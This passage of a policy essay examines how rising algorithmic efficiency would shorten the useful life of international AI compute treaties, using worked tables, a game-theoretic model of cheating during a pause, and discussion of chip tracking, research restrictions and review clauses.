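The table applies this to the 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP, which initially needs 29,000 H100s and 40 megawatts. It shows how many years pass before the run needs only 1,000 H100s (roughly the minimum that schemes for verifying large-scale compute would cover), before it draws only 1 megawatt, and before it fits on 16 H100s, the cluster limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The last column is for a run that starts ten times larger.

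| Yearly gain | 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | 16 H100s | 16 H100s, from 10^27 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2× | 4.9 | 5.3 | 10.8 | 14.1 |
| 3× | 3.1 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 8.9 |
| 10× | 1.5 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 20× | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 50× | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× to 10× a year, the range the evidence best supports, the run would fit under the treaty's limit after about three to seven years. In half that time, it would draw as little power as a large office building. The 50× row shows the top of the range that Epoch AI's Anson Ho considers likely, and developers probably couldn't sustain that pace for long.

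### What the arithmetic leaves out

These figures assume constant rates, but the rates may change. If small runs benefit less from new methods than large ones do, the last few steps down to 16 chips could take years longer. A project that trained for a year instead of 100 days could get down to 16 chips about 1.2 years earlier at a rate of 3× a year, or about seven months earlier at 10×.

Nobody knows how much compute a decisive model would take. Companies have already trained models with about 5×10^26 FLOP without gaining a decisive advantage, so the requirement with today's methods is presumably higher than 10^26 FLOP. Each tenfold increase in the requirement would add only 2.1 years if algorithms became 3× more efficient each year, and one year if they became 10× more efficient. For the training run to take ten years to shrink to 16 chips, it would have to start at about 945,000 H100s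 with 3× annual gains, which is almost two-thirds of Colossus 2. With 10× annual gains, it would have to start at 160 billion H100s.

Chip memory may limit how small a cluster can be. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes, enough to train a model with about 80 billion parameters at a reasonable speed. If developers kept dividing compute well between model size and data, the efficient version of the 10^26 FLOP model would have only about 20 billion parameters and would fit easily. If a decisive model has to be much larger than that, for example because it needs to store a lot of knowledge, a small cluster might be fast enough to train it but lack the memory.

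### Plan A's allowance of a few decades

Plan A assumes an agreement would have more time. According to Astral Codex Ten, the parties should finish their work before academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, which it takes to mean "before a few decades are up". Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000, would count as academic-grade. The 10^26 FLOP run would take 20 years to shrink enough to fit on that hardware if efficiency improved by only 1.5× a year. If the run required 10^28 FLOP, efficiency could improve by 1.8× a year over the same period.

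In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the agreement has to hold for less time than that, only the 11 years from the deal in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040. If the run required 10^26 FLOP in 2029, efficiency gains would have to stay below about 2× a year to keep the run from being possible on 16 chips during those 11 years. If it required 10^28 FLOP, the gains could reach 3× a year.

The allowance is therefore defensible only if dangerous AI needs far more compute than 10^26 FLOP or if Plan A succeeds in slowing algorithmic progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, modest measures could slow this progress, but stopping it entirely might take a general economic slowdown or measures that seem authoritarian. The scenario also relies on verification technology that inspectors don't have yet, including lie detectors, to convince both governments by 2040 that no covert project exists.

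### Why lost time is hard to win back

Barnett's *The Closing Window* lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI and rates how easily they could reverse each one. Continued algorithmic progress is one of five rated almost impossible to reverse. The others are new AI paradigms and greater use of inference, the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model, and the release of AIs that can operate on their own. Losing track of existing chips is rated only "difficult" to reverse, and a government that refuses inspections could later accept them.

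The ratings are Barnett's judgments, but this one seems right. Inspectors can find hidden chips or wait for them to break, but a better training method remains known once researchers discover it. Any time that passes before governments sign an agreement therefore shortens its useful life by the same amount. If the decisive requirement is 10^26 FLOP today and efficiency triples each year, two years of negotiation would cut the 6.8 years in the table to 4.8.

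Barnett also warns that governments may recognize a point of no return only after passing it, and advises them to act early. Barnett argues that the first steps, such as tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them, are fairly cheap and don't stop anyone from building AI. This is a response to people who think dangerous AI is far off and worry about acting too soon.

### When monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth

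An agreement could also fail because deterring violations has become too expensive, even while inspectors can still find them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this possibility for a pause in AI development, using some assumptions from Plan A.

In Gan's example, the leading country is six months ahead. If it stopped improving its models while the follower continued, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it makes most of its early progress by copying the leader and has less to copy as it gets closer. Under the agreement, both countries stop improving their models but continue safety research, so the gap between their models stays the same.

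Both countries' compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so the later the follower starts to cheat, the more chips it has and the sooner it reaches the level where the leader stopped. It would need 12 months if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started a year in, and 5.7 months if it started two years in. Discovery and response both have to happen within that time.

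Gan models this as a game. The leader proposes an amount of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it accepts, both countries pay for the monitoring, and each then decides whether to comply or cheat. If monitors catch one country cheating in time, the other restarts its own program and both are racing again. Each country values cooperation at 2.5, a successful breakout at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. A country that keeps waiting while its rival advances gets 0.6, so it prefers to restart.

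Compliance pays if

2.5 ≥ (chance of discovery in time × 1.0) + (chance of escaping discovery × 3.2)

If monitors would discover a violation at an average rate of m times a month, and the cheater needs w months to catch up, its chance of catching up undetected is e^(−m × w). For the agreement to hold, m must be at least 0.383 ÷ w. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, but monitoring reduces that gain by 27 × m, so neither will accept an m above about 0.056. Both conditions can be met only while w is at least 6.9 months, and w falls below that after 18.9 months.

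The table shows how other assumptions change the date.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation works |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never works |

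The 31.8-month figure comes from the pause's 36-month length. After month 31.8, the pause would end before a cheater could catch up, so Gan's game no longer applies.

### How much weight the example can bear

Gan describes the dates as boundaries for the chosen inputs and says no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and strategic control, so 18.9 months isn't a forecast. The direction of the effect is more reliable than the date. If compute keeps growing and nothing else changes, a cheater needs less and less time.

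Deterrence in this model is also weaker than most governments would want. At the minimum level of monitoring, a breakout has a 68 percent chance of going undetected. It still isn't worth attempting, because success is only slightly better than cooperation, while getting caught is much worse. Reducing that chance to 10 percent would take about 3.5 times as much monitoring as the countries are willing to buy, even at the start.

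The example also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is valuable in itself. With Gan's numbers, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the leader's frozen level, but the leader would restart on schedule and still be the first to build AI that outperforms top human experts. The follower's temporary lead might still be enough for an attack.

Gan also tests the scenario's much higher risks, under which an immediate race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. The leader would then rather tolerate cheating than restart the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. After about six months of safety research, racing becomes safe enough for the threat to work, but by month 10.4 monitoring has become too expensive. An agreement might therefore be weak in its first months as well as its last.

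### Extending the clock to better algorithms

The timing in Gan's model depends on growth in compute, so applying it to algorithmic efficiency is an inference. Compute that doubles every six months grows fourfold each year. If a threefold yearly gain in efficiency helped a cheater as much as tripling its chips, effective compute would grow twelvefold a year, doubling about every 3.3 months. That rate is close to the case in which cooperation lasts until month 10.9. This calculation may count some progress twice, because the follower in Gan's model already improves through its own research and by copying.

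Gan also assumes the cheater can use its country's growing stock of compute. Under an exposure agreement, a covert project would have only the chips it had hidden, so it would start with far less compute and need longer to catch up. Its effective compute would grow more slowly with a fixed number of chips, but better algorithms would still double it every 7.6 months if efficiency improved 3× a year, or every 3.6 months at 10×.

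### Limits that fall on a schedule

The parties to a treaty could lower its limits as efficiency improves. If inspectors have to monitor every cluster that could complete the 10^26 FLOP run within a year, they could at first ignore anything smaller than 7,900 H100s. The table shows the largest cluster they could safely ignore later.

| Years after the start | Gain of 2× | Gain of 3× | Gain of 10× |
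| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7,900 | 7,900 | 7,900 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 880 | 79 |
| 4 | 500 | 98 | Less than 1 |
| 6 | 120 | 11 | Less than 1 |
| 8 | 31 | 1 | Less than 1 |

This would let inspectors begin with a few large sites and give owners of smaller clusters time to prepare. MIRI's draft instead starts at 16 H100s, which would need about 500 years to complete the run at today's efficiency. The slack that makes this threshold look far too strict would last less than six years if efficiency improved 3× a year, and less than three at 10× a year.

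As the limit falls, it starts to cover universities, hospitals and small companies that have no interest in building dangerous AI. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a warning that simply lowering limits on metered compute to catch small AI systems would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses. Inspections would also become more numerous and intrusive. Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

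The main objection is that nobody knows how quickly the schedule should lower the limit. Over five years, algorithms that become 3× more efficient each year improve about 240-fold, while a rate of 10× a year gives a 100,000-fold improvement. If negotiators assumed 3× and the actual rate was 10×, the limit would end up about 400 times too high. They could recalculate it each year from the compute that declared models used, but Ansari reports that updates tend to lag behind algorithms and get held up by procedure.

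The European Union's experience isn't encouraging. Its AI Act allows the threshold of 10^25 FLOP to be changed but has no formula for changing it automatically. Ansari describes one proposal to raise it to 10^26, which makes sense for a law aimed at the largest models, since those keep growing. A limit meant to prevent a particular capability has to fall as algorithms improve, even though companies want permission for bigger runs.

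### Tracking chips from the factory

Under Scher and Thiergart's approach, inspectors would first locate AI chips by inspecting data centers or factories. They would then monitor the chips with security cameras or have the chips report their own locations. One way to check a chip's location is to measure how quickly it responds to servers around the world. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick response to a server shows that the chip is near that server. The chip identifies itself with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

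Tracking chips should stay useful longer than searching for large buildings, because each chip is just as traceable when a project needs fewer of them. The supply chain also changes slowly. Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, and considers tracking new chips considerably easier than finding those already sold. Governments could help by encouraging small buyers to rent computing remotely, which keeps the chips in a few large data centers.

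Waiting for chips that reliably measure their own use could take too long. Ansari estimates that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, or 5.5 to 8 years in all. If algorithms become 10× more efficient each year, the 10^26 FLOP run would fit on 16 chips well before then, and at 3× a year it would fit at around the same time. But cameras and inspections can start immediately, and Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in under two years and add it to existing chips.

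Tracking chips from the factory misses those smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's median estimate puts at roughly a third of the country's compute. These chips will eventually fail, but more slowly than algorithms improve. If half of a hidden stock failed over five years, less than eight months of algorithmic progress at 3× a year would make up for the loss.

The tracking would also have to become precise enough to detect 16 missing chips among the world's 15.7 million H100-equivalents (as of late 2025), or about one in a million. No inspection system is likely to account for every chip, so tracking can delay the smallest projects but probably can't rule them out.

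Plan A's chip tracking also faces a political objection. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds to several critics who likened it to an "Orwellian dystopia" or a global panopticon. The comparison seems exaggerated for specialized chips in commercial data centers. It would be more apt if ordinary graphics cards became sufficient for a decisive project and regulators had to track them too.

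### Restricting efficiency research

Restricting research could give governments much more time than lower limits or better tracking, because it slows efficiency gains instead of responding after they happen. If governments halved the exponential growth rate, turning 3× a year into 1.7×, the time until the run fits on 16 chips would double from 6.8 to 13.7 years. If efficiency were instead growing 10× a year, halving the rate would extend that time from 3.3 to 6.5 years. Lowering the limit from 16 chips to one would add only 2.5 years at 3× and 1.2 years at 10×.

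Scher and colleagues include restrictions on AI research in their draft treaty, and Barnett expects some to be necessary for any halt longer than a few months. The restrictions would ideally cover only research that makes AI more capable in general or easier to train across many sites. Governments would track researchers in these areas and interview them regularly. Barnett believes that few people can meaningfully advance the leading models, so a government might have trouble recruiting them for a secret program without anyone noticing.

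A critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion of Plan A wants to go further and restrict advanced AI knowledge to people with security clearances, who would face prosecution for sharing it. The critic's precedent is American secrecy rules for military radar, which date from the Second World War. AI has advanced mostly through researchers sharing ideas freely, the critic argues, as Google did with the Transformer, so even stopping ideas from leaving one company would slow the field.

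The AI Futures Project replies that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and the developers' safety claims. It is open to stricter measures if there is enough political support and a way to limit the harm. Secrecy could also lead foreign governments that can no longer read American research to spend more on research of their own.

Verifying such a ban would be hard. Researchers could move to countries that won't cooperate. A government might refuse to open its classified programs even if they contained no forbidden work, and its rival couldn't tell whether they did. Small experiments would also be hard to detect, and researchers could have developed about half of the important recent methods on eight H100s.

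Automated research is the most serious objection. Interviewing scientists achieves little if AI systems are doing the work, and Barnett lists the race among companies to automate AI research as one of the trends closing the window. Inspectors could look for forbidden research on declared chips by monitoring inference, which is more intrusive than checking for large training runs, but they couldn't monitor hidden chips at all. A restriction on research is therefore likely to work best if governments introduce it before such systems exist, and to weaken as AI systems do more of the work.

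### Publishing the research instead

Plan A would make AI research public and let regulators decide which methods companies may use. Neither country could then build a secret lead in algorithms, at least from declared work. Everyone would know how far the compute needed for a given capability had fallen, so negotiators could set limits accordingly. The blog Planned Obsolescence supports the idea because people might then learn which developments are dangerous and stop pursuing them.

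Forethought objects that this creates a growing stock of well-known methods that nobody is allowed to use. A defector could adopt all of them almost instantly. After five years of unused gains at 3× a year, that would have the same effect as multiplying its chips by about 240. Forethought fears that a single project could secretly reach superintelligence within a week, leaving others almost no time to respond. More projects would be able to do this as companies and countries acquire more compute.

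Publication keeps both sides' algorithms equally efficient, which helps most if the threshold is relative. Under an agreement that caps capability, publication seems to do more harm than good, because hidden projects can use the results too.

As a compromise, the two sides could publish how much compute each declared model took and how well it performed, but not the methods. Negotiators would get the numbers they need to adjust limits, and covert projects would learn much less. But each side would again have to worry about the other's secret algorithms.

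### Review and expiry dates

An expiry date alone can discourage cheating. In Gan's model, a secret program can't overtake the paused leader if the pause ends before the program catches up. A program started at month 12 needs 8.6 months to catch up, so it fails if the pause has less than 8.6 months left. Two countries could therefore agree on a short pause and keep renewing it, each time for a shorter period. After two years, a renewal would have to last less than 5.7 months.

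Deadlines for detecting violations would have to shorten too. A ten-month deadline for detecting and responding to any violation is short enough at the start of Gan's pause, but a year later a cheater could overtake the leader before the ten months were up.

A government that expects the pause to be renewed can start cheating in one period and finish in the next, so the expiry date deters it only if the other side might refuse to renew. Gan's game doesn't cover this problem. Gan does note, however, that repeated renewals can make cooperation easier, because each side has more future benefits to lose.

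Political changes may end an agreement before its technical terms do. Astral Codex Ten notes that the nuclear arms treaties START and New START together lasted a few decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. An agreement whose goal the parties can reach in about a decade may be more likely to hold than one that has to last indefinitely.

Letting an agreement expire becomes more dangerous the longer it has lasted, because the chips and unused algorithms that accumulate under a deal like Plan A would speed up any race that followed. Each side would also have a reason to spend the final months preparing for that race. An end date is safer if the parties have agreed on what replaces the old terms, or if they have limited chip production while the agreement was in force.

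A review clause avoids a sudden end, but it needs decision-making rules, which *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* says Plan A lacks. Without them, two governments that disagree about a limit would probably leave it unchanged, and it would become looser every year as algorithms improve. The treaty could instead tighten its limits automatically unless both governments agree to keep them. Either government could then veto relaxing the limits, which would help keep projects exposed but might make the treaty harder to sign.

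The reviews would have to be more frequent than those of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose parties hold review conferences every five years. If algorithms became 3× more efficient each year, the number of H100s needed to match the 10^26 FLOP run would fall from 29,000 to about 120 in five years. At 10× a year, one H100 would be enough.
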